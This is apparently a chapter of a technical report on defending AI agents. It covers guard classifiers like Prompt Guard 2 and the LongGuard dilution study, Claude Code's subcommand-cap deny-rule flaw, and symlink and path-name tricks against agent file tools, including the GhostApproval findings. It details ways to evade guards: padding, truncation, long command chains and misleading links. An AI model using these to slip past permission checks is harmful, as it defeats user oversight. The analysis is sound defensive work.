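Meta released the first Prompt Guard in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes it as a small filter built on a multilingual version of DeBERTa. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second version as one of three guards in an open-source system for agents. Meta also runs this system in production.

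Meta's *PromptGuard 2*, a page in the LlamaFirewall documentation, lists a "tokenization fix" among the model's improvements. hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a copy of Meta's description of the model, explains that the modified tokenizer is meant to resist inserted whitespace and fragmented tokens. The tokenizer repairs the text itself, so an application that uses the model's own tokenizer gets this fix without adding a separate cleaning step.

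On Meta's private English benchmark, the share of attacks detected at a 1% false-alarm rate rose from 21.2% in the first version to 97.5% in the larger second-version model. In the model card, Meta credits this increase to a new training objective, which discourages the model from fitting the harmless training examples too closely. In AgentDojo, a simulated test environment for agents, the share of attacks prevented rose from 67.6% to 81.2% when the guard was allowed to reduce useful work by 3%. Both comparisons reflect all the changes between versions. To isolate the tokenizer's effect, Meta would have to test the old and new tokenizers with the same training objective, on text with the alterations the new one should resist. The model card includes no such result. Meta also warns in the card that attackers may develop methods to avoid detection.

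The experiments on AI-text detectors are somewhat relevant because the detector DeBERTa-ConPara and Prompt Guard 2 both build on DeBERTa. But Prompt Guard 2 has a modified tokenizer and a different task, so the percentages from those experiments can't be used to estimate its performance.

Evaluations of complete guards do not always fill this gap. Louck and colleagues' payment scanner relies partly on text patterns, so its results are limited evidence about trained classifiers. It raised six false alarms on varied harmless text: two on store policies whose Hebrew wording resembled commands, two on code that appeared near words about payment, and two on numbered tutorial steps. A test of harmless text should include such material as well as unusual characters.

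### How far a robustness result reaches

A good result applies only to the variations tested, in the languages and kinds of text the test included. If a guard detects all 300 samples of one variation, its miss rate on similar samples is probably below 1%. It may still miss untested variations, which an attacker will look for.

A classifier's average detection rate can hide its failure on one variation. The worst classifier in the table above caught 79% of AI texts overall but almost none with zero-width spaces. Developers therefore need a separate detection rate for each variation, along with the false-alarm rate for harmless text with the same change. Even a 1% false-alarm rate matters for an agent that reads many pages, because a guard that checks 10,000 harmless ones a day would block about 100 of them.

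Developers should also keep some test data that played no part in choosing the model. Mady and colleagues' RoBERTa classifier led the BERT version by 9 points on their own validation texts but trailed it by 19 on the hidden test. For guards in use, Schwarz recommends keeping a permanent collection of altered texts for regression testing. Running these tests after every update to the classifier, its tokenizer or the protected model would show whether a previously fixed mismatch has returned.

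## Inputs longer than the guard can examine

Even a guard that interprets every character correctly needs time and memory, so most guards limit how much input they examine. An agent may exceed that limit when it reads a 60-page manual or writes a shell command that contains an entire script.

Suppose someone hides the sentence "Reply only in French" on page 50 of a 60-page manual, and a guard must check the manual for planted instructions before the agent reads it. If the guard's software cuts the manual off after page 10, the sentence never reaches the guard, which is called truncation. If the guard reads from the start but stops after a fixed amount of analysis, the outcome depends on what its developers chose to do with the rest. If the guard reads all 60 pages, the sentence may have too little influence on the verdict, which is called dilution.

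### Text that never reaches the guard

Web application firewalls had this problem first. A firewall has to hold a request in memory to inspect it, so many inspect the body only up to a set size. The administrator chooses whether to block larger requests or let them through with the rest unread. Letting them through keeps large uploads working, but anyone can avoid inspection by sending enough harmless data first.

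Classifiers have a similar limit, measured in tokens. Most guard models have a limit of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on two small guard models from Astroware AI. Shortening a longer text to fit removes either the most recent content at the end or the earlier context at the start. An attacker who knows which end the software drops can put the unsafe text there. Counting characters doesn't guarantee that a text will fit, because lookalike letters use more tokens than ordinary ones.

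Truncation lets text go unchecked only if the receiver gets more of it than the guard did. If an application cuts a web page to 2,000 tokens and gives the same shortened page to the guard and the agent's model, the agent loses information but reads nothing unchecked. Truncating both copies doesn't work for shell commands, because the first half of a command may do something different from the whole.

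Truncation can also affect monitoring after the fact. *Claude Code v2.1.213 to v2.1.214 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) mentions a 60 KB limit on each piece of content that Claude Code exports to logging systems. Administrators have been able to change this limit since July 2026. A monitor that relied on these logs would miss anything beyond the limit, even though the agent had acted on the full content.

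### How detection falls with length

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026), published in August, measured dilution by testing 13 open guard models, which label requests and answers as safe or unsafe according to their content. Two of the models have both a strict and a lenient setting, so the experiment covered 15 configurations.

The researchers took short texts with known labels from 17 existing test collections and padded each with harmless passages from English Wikipedia. They first checked the passages with a group of guards and discarded any that a guard flagged. They used eight total lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words, and put the labelled text at the start, the end or one of three points in between. This produced 30,400 samples.

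The table shows the recall (the percentage of unsafe texts flagged) of four of the guards and the average over all 15 configurations.

| Guard | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard (20B) | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
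| Average of all 15 | 73.1 | 60.8 | 43.8 | 31.2 | 23.0 |

On 256-word texts, WildGuard was slightly better than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard. On 4,096-word texts, WildGuard missed six of every seven unsafe texts, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's performance barely changed. A benchmark of short prompts would not have shown this difference.

The fall could have two causes. Guards might handle long inputs poorly, perhaps because they were trained on short texts, or the unsafe text might have less effect as its share of the input shrinks. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues made another 8,800 samples that are just as long but contain only copies of the unsafe text, so its share stays the same at every length.

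With harmless filler, mean recall fell from 76.0% at the shortest length to 25.1% at the longest. With repeated unsafe text, it fell from 85.4% to 67.5%. The first two figures differ from the table's last row because they leave out the two lenient settings. Length alone therefore seems to explain about 18 points of the drop with harmless filler, and dilution most of the other 33. This split is rough because a text that repeats one request hundreds of times is conspicuous.

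The guards' average accuracy on safe texts fell by only 1.3 points. A developer who learned about errors only from complaints about blocked texts would probably not notice that the guard had stopped catching unsafe ones.

Four models also began to give answers that the software could not read as a verdict, in 6.5% to 39.7% of cases at the longest length. The researchers counted every such answer as an error, so an unsafe text that produced one was recorded as a miss. An application that fails closed would instead have blocked every text that produced such an answer, whether unsafe or harmless.

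### Why a passage loses its influence

A language model combines information from different tokens using attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the next step of the calculation. The weights add up to 1, so any weight given to additional text leaves less for the unsafe passage.

Chen and colleagues measured the weights in six of the guards at the point where each produces its verdict. Between the shortest and longest inputs, the total weight on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. The inputs had grown 128-fold, so the guards still gave the passage disproportionate weight. But as that weight fell, the "unsafe" score's lead over the "safe" score shrank and, in many cases, reversed. The lead did not shrink in this way when the unsafe text filled the whole input.

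In a further test on the three longest lengths, the researchers hid everything except the unsafe passage from the guards' attention, and recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead left only an equal amount of random filler visible, the guards still flagged 24.0% of the inputs. Some of the apparent detections in long texts may therefore be accidental, or the masking itself may disrupt the guards. The rise to 70.2% is still good evidence that the filler caused most of the misses.

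Guards caught more unsafe text near the beginning or end of a prompt than in the middle, and the difference grew from about 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384 words.

Recall also fell with filler other than Wikipedia text. With source code, the average recall of the same six guards fell from 83.7% to 49.0%, and with real chat conversations and Chinese text it fell by similar or larger amounts. The code result is the most relevant to coding agents, which often read long source files. It is still indirect evidence about agents, because the guards were tested on detecting harmful requests and answers, whereas an agent's guard may have to detect planted instructions or judge a tool call. The experiment also covered only open models with up to 20 billion parameters. A larger classifier might do better, but a developer would have to test it on inputs as long as those their agent handles.

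### Checking a long text in pieces

If dilution is the main problem, a guard can reduce it by judging the text in pieces. Chen and colleagues call this chunked detection. The software cuts an input of $L$ words into

$$N=\lceil L/W\rceil$$

windows of $W$ words, runs the guard on each window separately, and treats the whole input as unsafe if any window is. A passage of 100 words makes up 0.3% of a 32,768-word document but 39% of a 256-word window. The method needs no retraining and no access to the inside of the guard.

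The best window size varied with the guard and the length of the text, so the researchers chose a setting for each guard and length using one part of their data and tested it on the rest. They measured the result with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the proportion of flagged texts that are unsafe. Chunking raised the six guards' average F1 from 64.9 to 82.0 overall, and from 40.2 to 79.4 at 32,768 words.

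Splitting did not help short texts; at 256 words, every fixed window size gave a slightly lower average than the unsplit text. The benefit also varied greatly between guards. Across five test datasets, two NemotronGuard models gained about 40 points each, while PolyGuard, which already handled long text fairly well, gained none.

Chunking requires more computation. The guard processed 1.44 times as many tokens as in a single check at 256 words, and 2.94 times as many at 32,768 words. It first checks the whole text and then, if it finds nothing, usually reads everything again in windows. Each window presumably also needs its own copy of the guard's instructions, which would explain why the token count can be more than double that of a single check.

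Chen and colleagues also tested a method that needs less computation. It strengthens the parts of the guard's attention that respond most to unsafe passages. This raised the average F1 to 76.4 and processed at most 1.76 times as many tokens. But the method requires access to the guard's internals, so developers can't apply it to a closed guard that they use through an online service.

### Overlapping windows

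Separate windows create a new problem at their edges. If a boundary falls in the middle of an instruction, neither half may look suspicious. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a version in which the windows overlap. Each window starts a fixed distance, called the stride, after the previous one. For windows of $W$ tokens and a stride of $S$, a text of $L$ tokens that doesn't fit in one window needs

$$N=\left\lceil\frac{L-W}{S}\right\rceil+1$$

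windows. With the report's example of 4,096-token windows and a stride of 2,048, a text of 10,000 tokens needs four. Without overlap it would need three. In return, any passage of up to 2,048 tokens lies completely inside at least one window. A developer can change the stride later without retraining the guard.

The report's benchmark results are for single prompts, so they don't show how much the windows improve detection. The example's window of 4,096 tokens, roughly 3,000 English words, may also be too large. Large windows still cover the whole text, but they can dilute the content the guard needs to detect. Astroware trained its models on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens. In the *LongGuard* experiment, average recall had already dropped to 61% at 1,024 words, and the windows that worked best on average had 128 or 256 words.

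*HaloGuard 1.0* also presents the method as a defence against unsafe requests scattered through a long text. This works only if at least one window contains enough of the request to look unsafe. *Prompt Overflow* (May 2026) reports that evidence spread thinly across windows remains a weakness.

### False alarms accumulate

When one flagged window is enough to block a document, each additional window is another chance to block it by mistake. If a guard wrongly flags a harmless window with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in $N$ windows is

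$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

When $p$ is 1%, four windows give a false-alarm rate of 3.9%, which may be tolerable. Sixty-four windows give 47%, so the guard would block almost half the harmless documents of that length. To bring the rate for a 64-window document back to 1%, the developer would need to lower $p$ to about 0.016%, and the stricter threshold would miss more unsafe text.

Errors in real documents are correlated. Neighbouring windows usually share a subject and a style, and overlapping windows also share words, so a guard that accepts one window is likely to accept the next. Chen and colleagues measured the following average rates for the six guards with 512-word windows.

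| Length of text | Windows | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 1 | 14.2% |
| 4,096 words | 8 | 22.2% |
| 16,384 words | 32 | 29.7% |
| 32,768 words | 64 | 34.9% |

The rate in the first row is high because many of the harmless texts came from collections designed to be difficult. If each added window contributed an independent error, the increase from one window to eight would imply an error rate of about 1.4% per added window, but the increase from one to 64 would imply only 0.4%. False alarms therefore rose more slowly than the formula predicts from the shorter texts.

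False alarms still rose a great deal. With 64-word windows, the longest texts needed 512 windows each, and the guards flagged 75.5% of the harmless texts of that length. Even with the settings chosen for each guard and length, chunking raised the overall false-alarm rate from 16.9% to 29.4%. The rates on ordinary web pages could be higher, because the researchers removed the filler passages most likely to cause false alarms before the test.

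A developer can reduce this problem by having a small guard scan all the windows and pass the flagged ones, with some surrounding text, to a larger model for a second check. The larger model reads a few hundred words instead of the whole document. *HaloGuard 1.0* proposes a similar division of work for borderline prompts, with a 0.8-billion-parameter model as the first check and a 4-billion-parameter model as the second. The second check can remove false alarms but cannot recover anything the first one missed.

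### A limit that weakened deny rules

Dilution doesn't affect rule matchers, because the amount of other text doesn't change whether a pattern matches. But rule matchers can run out of time. Claude Code, for example, has to check each subcommand of a compound shell command, and whoever writes the command decides how many subcommands it has.

In spring 2026 the security firm Adversa studied leaked source code of Claude Code and found that the program checked only a fixed number of subcommands. SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit* reports that when a command prohibited by the user's deny rules exceeded that number, Claude Code asked the user for permission instead of refusing to run it.

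Asking the user for approval weakens a deny rule, so it is not equivalent to failing closed, even though nothing runs until the user agrees. The user already refused such commands by writing the rule. Asking again gives an attacker a second chance with a person who, as described earlier, approves nearly every prompt. The command is also very long, so the forbidden part may be far below the lines that the person reads.

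The consequences are worse when nobody reads the prompt. Claude Code has a mode that skips permission prompts, which Anthropic says to use only in isolated environments such as containers. Developers also build automated workflows in which a program answers the prompts. IT Brief New Zealand's *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows* (2026) describes the flaw in that setting. If the program approves every prompt, a limit that changes "deny" to "ask" in effect changes it to "allow".

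Automation can also have the opposite effect, turning an "ask" into a refusal. In a test of a different rule, Ishikawa ran Claude Code non-interactively and asked it to write a file to each of two folders, only one of which was covered by an allow rule. Claude Code created the file in the covered folder but not the other one, for which it would have asked permission in an interactive session. A developer who relies on escalation has to know which outcome the agent's current mode produces.

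VPNCentral's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* says that Anthropic fixed the flaw on April 1, 2026 in version 2.1.90, and cites a line about deny rules that weakened after a parsing failure. In the copy of the release notes at NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90*, that line is about PowerShell, whereas Adversa found the cap in the code for Bash, the usual Unix shell. It is therefore plausible but not certain that the line refers to the same flaw. Anthropic's current documentation describes the intended behaviour, which is that a deny rule applies if any subcommand matches it, including one nested inside another command.

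### Which way a limit should fail

Claude Code now also has a length limit. Ishikawa reports that since version 2.1.214, released in July 2026, commands of more than 10,000 characters never run automatically. Anthropic's description of manual mode, in which the user approves actions, says that these commands always prompt because they exceed what the analysis can parse. Claude Code also requires approval for shorter commands that it cannot fully parse, instead of treating them as harmless reads. The parsing is specific to shell syntax, but the principle of requiring approval for input that cannot be fully examined applies to any guard with a limit.

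Both limits lead to a prompt. The subcommand cap weakened the guard because it prompted for input that should have been refused, while the length limit strengthens it by prompting for input that might otherwise be approved automatically.

A developer can prevent the first kind of error by ranking the verdicts from "allow" through "ask" to "deny" and always using the stricter of two results:

$$v=\max(v_{\text{read}},\,v_{\text{limit}}).$$

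Here $v_{\text{read}}$ is the verdict on the part the guard analysed, and $v_{\text{limit}}$ is the response to exceeding the limit. If the guard finds a forbidden subcommand before it stops, the verdict remains "deny".

That is not enough if the forbidden subcommand comes after the point where the analysis stops. The guard has then found nothing wrong, so $v_{\text{read}}$ may be "allow", and the result depends entirely on $v_{\text{limit}}$. Setting $v_{\text{limit}}$ to "ask" protects against unwanted automatic approvals, but a deny rule that must hold without exception requires "deny".

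### Refusing, escalating or computing more

Refusal works best for tool calls because, as with malformed input, the model can try again. It can split an overlong command into several calls that the guard can analyse completely. But the model may also save the long script to a file and run it with a short command. The guard then has to check the file's contents, or the script will run unexamined.

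Escalation is useful only if the person can examine what the guard could not. In October 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code's list of recently blocked actions so that users can't approve a call they can't read in full, even if the only obstacle is a small terminal window. Ordinary prompts offer a "don't ask again" option only when they can show everything it would allow. These measures guarantee that the text is available, but users may still not read it. Carefully reading a command of 10,000 characters, about 200 lines of code, takes several minutes.

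When no one is available to answer, the developer needs to explicitly set escalated calls to be refused. In November 2026, Anthropic added a setting that denies any call that would otherwise wait for permission and lets the agent continue its turn. Another new option is for developers who build agents with Anthropic's software kit and write their own checks. It blocks an action if the check fails, instead of letting the action run. This would matter if a check crashed on an unusually long input.

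Using more computation is the natural choice for material that the agent has to read and cannot shorten, such as a contract or a log file. Sliding windows use roughly three times the tokens of a single check, which may be practical even for very long documents, especially with a small guard. Delay is a harder problem than the extra computation. *HaloGuard 1.0* recommends its sliding windows mainly for asynchronous monitoring, where the check runs in the background while the main system continues. An alarm could then arrive after the agent has sent an email or deleted a file.

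A developer could avoid most of this delay by letting the model start processing the document while the guard checks the windows, and holding back every tool call until the guard has finished. The guard would still need a maximum input length, since an attacker could otherwise overload it with enormous documents. The application can refuse a longer document or pass on only the part that the guard has checked.

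## File paths and web addresses with several names

A guard can read all of a short tool call and still fail to identify the file or server the call will reach, because the operating system or network determines what a path or web address refers to. The same file or server often has several names.

### One file, several names

On Linux and macOS, a folder works like a table that pairs each name with a number identifying a file on that disk. To follow a path such as `/home/ana/diary/notes/today.txt`, the operating system looks up `home` in the top folder, then `ana` in the folder it finds there, and so on. Different paths can lead to the same file for several reasons.

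- *Relative segments.* A path can contain a single dot, as in Ana's `./notes/today.txt`, or two dots, the step to a parent folder that IIS failed to detect in 2000.
- *Letter case.* On some systems, `Notes` and `notes` are the same folder.
- *Symbolic links.* A symbolic link is a small file that contains another path. When the operating system reaches one, it continues from the path inside.
- *Hard links.* A hard link is a second table entry with the same number. Neither entry is the original, and deleting one leaves the other working.

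A guard cannot resolve symbolic links by editing the text of a path, because only the file system records where each link points. Suppose `/home/ana/diary/latest` is a symbolic link to `/srv/archive/2026`, and the agent asks for `/home/ana/diary/latest/../index.txt`. A guard that simply deletes `latest/..` gets `/home/ana/diary/index.txt`. The operating system follows the link first and then moves up to the parent folder, so it opens `/srv/archive/index.txt`.

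Hard links are harder to handle than symbolic links because they don't point to another path that a guard can follow. If `shared/poem.txt` and `diary/poem.txt` are hard links to one file, each path resolves to itself, and a rule about the diary folder does not match the name in the shared folder. A guard can check how many names a file has and escalate if there is more than one, but some package managers create thousands of hard links to save space, so this check could escalate many harmless files. Git, the version-control system that most projects use, stores symbolic links but not hard links. A downloaded project can contain a misleading symbolic link from the start, but someone has to create a hard link on the machine itself.

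### Whole components, not prefixes

Suppose Ana allows the agent to work in `/home/ana/diary`, and the guard approves any path that begins with that text. The guard would also approve `/home/ana/diary-backup/2019.txt`, which is in a different folder.

Splitting both paths at the slashes and comparing their components prevents the mistake. The permitted folder becomes the list (home, ana, diary) and the request becomes (home, ana, diary-backup, 2019.txt). The third components differ, so the request is outside the folder. Adding a slash to the end of the permitted path before comparing has the same effect, if the guard has already removed relative segments and resolved links.

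The developers of the MCP filesystem server, which gives agents access to folders the user has chosen, had to correct this error in 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) records that the server could open unintended files when the beginning of their path matched a permitted folder. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), recorded the same day, adds that symbolic links inside a permitted folder could also lead to files outside it. Release 2025.7.1 fixed both flaws, each of which has a severity of 9.6 out of 10. A guard needs to resolve symbolic links and then compare whole path components, because either fix alone leaves the other flaw open.

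### Letter case

Normally, Linux treats `Diary` and `diary` as different file names, while Windows and macOS treat them as the same. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, protects some of its settings files from that agent, including the one that configures its MCP tools. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59944 Detail* (2025), the check for these files was case-sensitive in versions up to 1.6.23, even on systems that ignore case when matching file names. A prompt injection could therefore make the agent change a protected file and, through it, run the attacker's code.

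The security company Lakera reports that Cursor 1.7 normalizes paths and ignores case when it compares them. This is safe for a deny rule on any system, though it may inconvenience Linux users by blocking a file whose name differs from the forbidden one only in case. An allow rule that ignored case on Linux could permit access to both `diary` and `Diary` when the user had named only one.

A guard could apply the file system's own rule, but that rule can vary between disks on one computer. A month after the letter-case record, GCVE (2025) listed another Cursor advisory about sensitive files, this one involving path name quirks on NTFS, the usual Windows file system. Correcting one kind of alternative name evidently did not cover the rest. A guard that compares the numbers identifying files does not need a list of alternative names.

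### Why allow and deny rules treat links differently

Claude Code has had two published flaws in how it applied deny rules to symbolic links. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) describes versions before 1.0.120, which did not account for links when checking deny rules. If the user had denied access to a file but the agent could reach a link to it, the agent could open the file. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), published four months later, describes a similar flaw in versions before 2.1.7, which did not strictly enforce deny rules on files reached through a link.

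The program now checks both the path the agent requested and the path it resolves to. The table shows when a rule about a folder applies.

| Requested path | Resolved path | Allow rule | Deny rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the folder | Inside | Applies | Applies |
| Inside | Outside | Does not apply | Applies |
| Outside | Inside | Does not apply | Applies |
| Outside | Outside | Does not apply | Does not apply |

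The second row is the case described earlier, in which a link inside a permitted folder leads out of it. In the third row, a link outside the folder leads into it. A deny rule has to apply in that case, or the link would expose the forbidden file, as in both flaws.

In the third row, an allow rule should not apply even though the user has permitted the file that the tool would open. The soundness condition would be satisfied at the moment of the check, but the link is outside the permitted folder, and another program may be able to redirect it before the tool opens the file. Refusing to approve the request automatically causes little inconvenience, because the agent can ask again with the file's real path.

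Resolving links can also block legitimate access. If Ana's diary folder is a link to a synchronized drive, an allow rule for the folder's usual name doesn't cover its files, because they resolve to the drive. She would have to write the rule for the real location and have the agent use that path.

The path in a deny rule can also contain a link. On macOS, `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`. Anthropic documents that before version 2.1.268, a deny rule written for a linked folder did not apply when the agent gave the folder's real location. A guard therefore has to resolve the paths in its rules as well as those in requests. For the command that moves a session to another folder, Claude Code also checks deny rules against every intermediate link, so a rule still applies when a chain of links passes through a forbidden folder and ends elsewhere.

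### Resolving a path safely

Suppose the agent wants to add a line to `notes/today.txt` and may write only in `/home/ana/diary`. A careful tool takes four steps.

1. *Resolve the path.* The guard turns the request into a full path, follows every link, and gets `/home/ana/diary/notes/today.txt`. It records the number of the file and of the disk that holds it. It also resolves the permitted folder.
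2. *Compare.* The guard compares the two resolved paths component by component, and checks the deny rules against both the requested and the resolved path.
3. *Open the file without following new links.* The resolved path contained no links at the time of the check, so any link in it now is new. The tool tells the operating system to refuse links when it opens the file. It must not use the option that empties an existing file on opening, since that would erase the contents before the last step.
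4. *Confirm the object.* Opening a file gives the program a handle, a reference to the file itself. The tool asks for the file and disk numbers behind the handle and compares them with those from step 1. If they match, it writes through the handle, which stays attached to the same file even if someone renames it or puts another in its place.

A new file has no number yet, so the guard resolves the parent folder and adds the new name. The tool then creates the file with an option that fails if anything with that name already exists.

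Step 1 can fail, for example when links form a loop, and the guard then has to refuse the operation. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, Cursor's agent before version 3.0 resolved the path of each write to check that the target was inside the project. If it could not resolve the path, it used the original one and wrote without approval, so a link that it failed to resolve could lead to a write outside the project. Claude Code's file tools refuse the operation when they cannot determine where a path leads.

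Some paths point to another computer, and just resolving one can contact that computer. On Windows, this can send it the user's credentials, so a guard that resolves every path before applying its rules may already have leaked them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's file-reading tools check network paths separately. Since version 2.1.292, allow rules and hooks cannot skip the resulting prompt, and auto mode passes it to the user instead of the classifier.

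### The check-to-use gap

A tool that omits steps 3 and 4 resolves the path once when the guard checks it and again when the tool opens it. If a folder or link on the path changes in between, the tool can open a different file from the one the guard approved.

In ordinary programs, the gap between checking a path and using it often lasts only microseconds, so an attacker has to be quick or lucky. An agent's gap can be much longer because the guard may wait for a person to answer a prompt. Meanwhile, a script the agent started earlier may still be running, or a second agent may be working in the same folder. When one of Claude Code's tools opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the approved location. If checking the path and opening the file are separate operations, a very short gap remains.

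Operating systems can remove that part of the gap by resolving and opening a path in one call. The Linux manual page *openat2(2)* describes such a call, available since kernel version 5.6. The program supplies a handle to a starting folder, a path and restrictions, and the kernel applies the restrictions to each component as it resolves the path.

| Restriction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `O_NOFOLLOW` | Refuses a symbolic link in the last component only |
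| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | Refuses a symbolic link anywhere in the path |
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Refuses a path that leaves the starting folder at any point |
| `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | Treats the starting folder as the top of the file system |
| `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | Refuses to cross into another mounted disk or folder |

`O_NOFOLLOW` is older and more widely available, but it checks only whether the last component of a path is a symbolic link. If `notes` in `notes/today.txt` is a link, the flag has no effect, because `today.txt` is an ordinary file.

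`RESOLVE_BENEATH` suits a tool that is allowed to work in only one folder. If the path steps up to a parent folder and the kernel can't be sure that the step stayed inside the allowed folder, perhaps because another program was moving folders at the time, the call returns an error and the tool can try again. An earlier version of this restriction in FreeBSD, another Unix system, had a bug that made it effectively insecure. FreeBSD 13 replaced it with one that works like the Linux version.

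These restrictions can break ordinary work. The manual warns that users rely heavily on symbolic links, and that a system update can turn a normal folder into a link. It recommends letting users switch off `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` unless the program needs it for a specific security purpose. Developers also have to make the system call directly, because the standard C library on most Linux systems has no function for it.

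The call doesn't replace the guard's other checks. A hard link inside the starting folder satisfies `RESOLVE_BENEATH` regardless of the file's other names. The restriction also doesn't block forbidden files inside the permitted folder, so the guard still has to apply its deny rules, preferably to the object the handle refers to.

A sandbox provides similar protection when the agent starts a program whose file operations the guard never receives. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) compared guards and sandboxes on one attack task, in which planted instructions told an agent to change a protected file through an alternative path. The agent changed the file when there was no control or only a guard that checked the path text. In all four configurations with a sandbox, the request passed the text checks, but the operating system refused the write. Each configuration had only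 two runs, all with the same small local model, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but does not estimate how often guards fail this way.

### GhostApproval

An approval prompt also depends on how a guard interprets a path, and it can mislead the person who answers it if that interpretation is wrong. In *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, the cloud security company Wiz tested six AI coding assistants on projects that contained a symbolic link. The link had the name of an ordinary project file but led to a sensitive file elsewhere on the developer's computer. Wiz reports that all six followed the link when they wrote to the file, which could give an attacker control of the computer.

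The approval prompts did not show the file that the assistant would change. In Claude Code, the agent identified the real target in its reasoning, but the prompt showed the user the harmless name. Three other products wrote to the file before the user made a decision.

| Product | What the user saw | Outcome by July 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button after the write | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
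| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name | Report rejected; newer versions warn the user |
| Augment | No prompt for reads or writes | Report acknowledged, no fix announced |
| Cursor | A proposed edit under the link's name | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the link's name | Fixed on May 22, 2026 |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons after the write | Report acknowledged, no fix announced |

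Wiz distinguishes between following a link without checking where it leads and misrepresenting critical information in the user interface. The second weakness remains a problem even if the program has resolved the path correctly for its own use. The accounts of the Cursor flaw show the difference. Wiz describes a user who clicks "Accept" after being shown the wrong name, while NVD's entry for the same vulnerability number describes a write that needed no approval.

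Anthropic replied that the scenario was outside its threat model. Users have to confirm that they trust a folder when they start Claude Code in it, and in this scenario they had also approved the edit. Wiz countered that a person cannot give informed consent to a change when the prompt names the wrong file. Wiz has the better argument about the prompt. Trust in a folder could reasonably cover the files in it, but the edit changed a file outside it, and nothing on the screen showed this. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) presents the dispute as an open design question about whether a tool should protect users from a deceptive project or leave them to recognize it themselves.

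Other vendors use different criteria for what counts as a vulnerability. *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), a bulletin from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, classifies the missing check for links as a vulnerability. It also classifies a second flaw in the product as one, though an attacker can exploit that flaw only if the user has already trusted the project.

It is unclear when Claude Code began to warn users about symbolic links. The day before publication, Anthropic told Wiz that the warning had existed since version 2.1.32, released on February 5, 2026, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected and confirms the warning only from version 2.1.173 onward. The warning may not have appeared in every case at first, but neither company explains the discrepancy.

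Claude Code's editing tools now refuse to write to a path that is itself a symbolic link and direct the model to the link's target. The model then has to request the real file by name, so the rules and the prompt both use that name. If a folder in the path is a link and the write would land outside the working folders, the prompt shows the resolved path.

Wiz recommends that all such tools resolve links before showing a prompt, warn clearly when the target is outside the project, and write nothing until the user agrees. Showing the correct path will not stop every bad edit, given how readily the testers described earlier approved plainly dangerous commands. But it lets an attentive user spot and reject a bad edit, and a program can use the resolved path to refuse the write automatically.

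### Normalizing a web address

The web address `https://library.example:443/books/atlas?page=2#map` has a scheme (`https`), a host (`library.example`), a port (`443`), a path (`/books/atlas`), a query (`page=2`) and a fragment (`map`), which marks a place within the page. RFC 3986 defines these parts and the ways two addresses can differ in spelling but mean the same thing.

Suppose a guard receives `HTTPS://Library.Example:443/books/./old/../%61tlas`. It can normalize the address in four steps.

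1. *Letter case.* The scheme and host ignore case, so the guard converts them to small letters. The path keeps its capitals, because a server may treat `/Books` and `/books` as different pages. The hexadecimal digits of percent escapes become capitals.
2. *Percent escapes.* The guard decodes escapes that stand for letters, digits, hyphens, periods, underscores and tildes, which never need one. Here `%61` becomes `a`.
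3. *Dot segments.* The guard removes single dots, and removes each pair of dots together with the segment before it. The path becomes `/books/atlas`.
4. *Defaults of the scheme.* Port 443 is the default for `https`, so the guard drops it. If the path were empty, the guard would replace it with a single slash.

The result is `https://library.example/books/atlas`. For a web address, unlike a file path on a disk, editing the text is the correct way to remove the dots, because the standard defines the removal as a text operation.

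Other escapes have to stay in place, because they may stand for characters that separate the parts of an address. Suppose a music site uses the path `/bands/AC%2FDC`, in which `%2F` stands for a slash in the band's name. If the guard splits the path before decoding it, the name stays one segment, "AC/DC", but if it decodes first, the name becomes two segments, "AC" and "DC". *URI Generic Syntax* (Berners-Lee, 2005) therefore requires programs to split an address before decoding it, and advises running security checks on the decoded parts.

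The standard's comparison methods are designed to recognize as many equivalent addresses as possible without treating different ones as equivalent. They can't prove that two addresses lead to different things, because someone who owns two domains can put the same page on both. A deny list of web addresses is therefore unreliable however well the guard normalizes them. An allow list doesn't have this weakness, because a second address that doesn't match the list is blocked.

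### Comparing the parsed host

For an agent that fetches pages, the most important part of a web address is usually the host, because it determines which server receives the request. A guard has to extract the host with a parser before comparing it, for the same reason it has to split a file path.

NVD's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail* explains that before version 1.0.111, Claude Code's page-fetching tool recognized trusted domains by checking whether the address began with one. Anyone could pass this check by registering a longer domain that began with the same text. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026), the tool could then contact an attacker's server without asking the user and possibly leak data to it.

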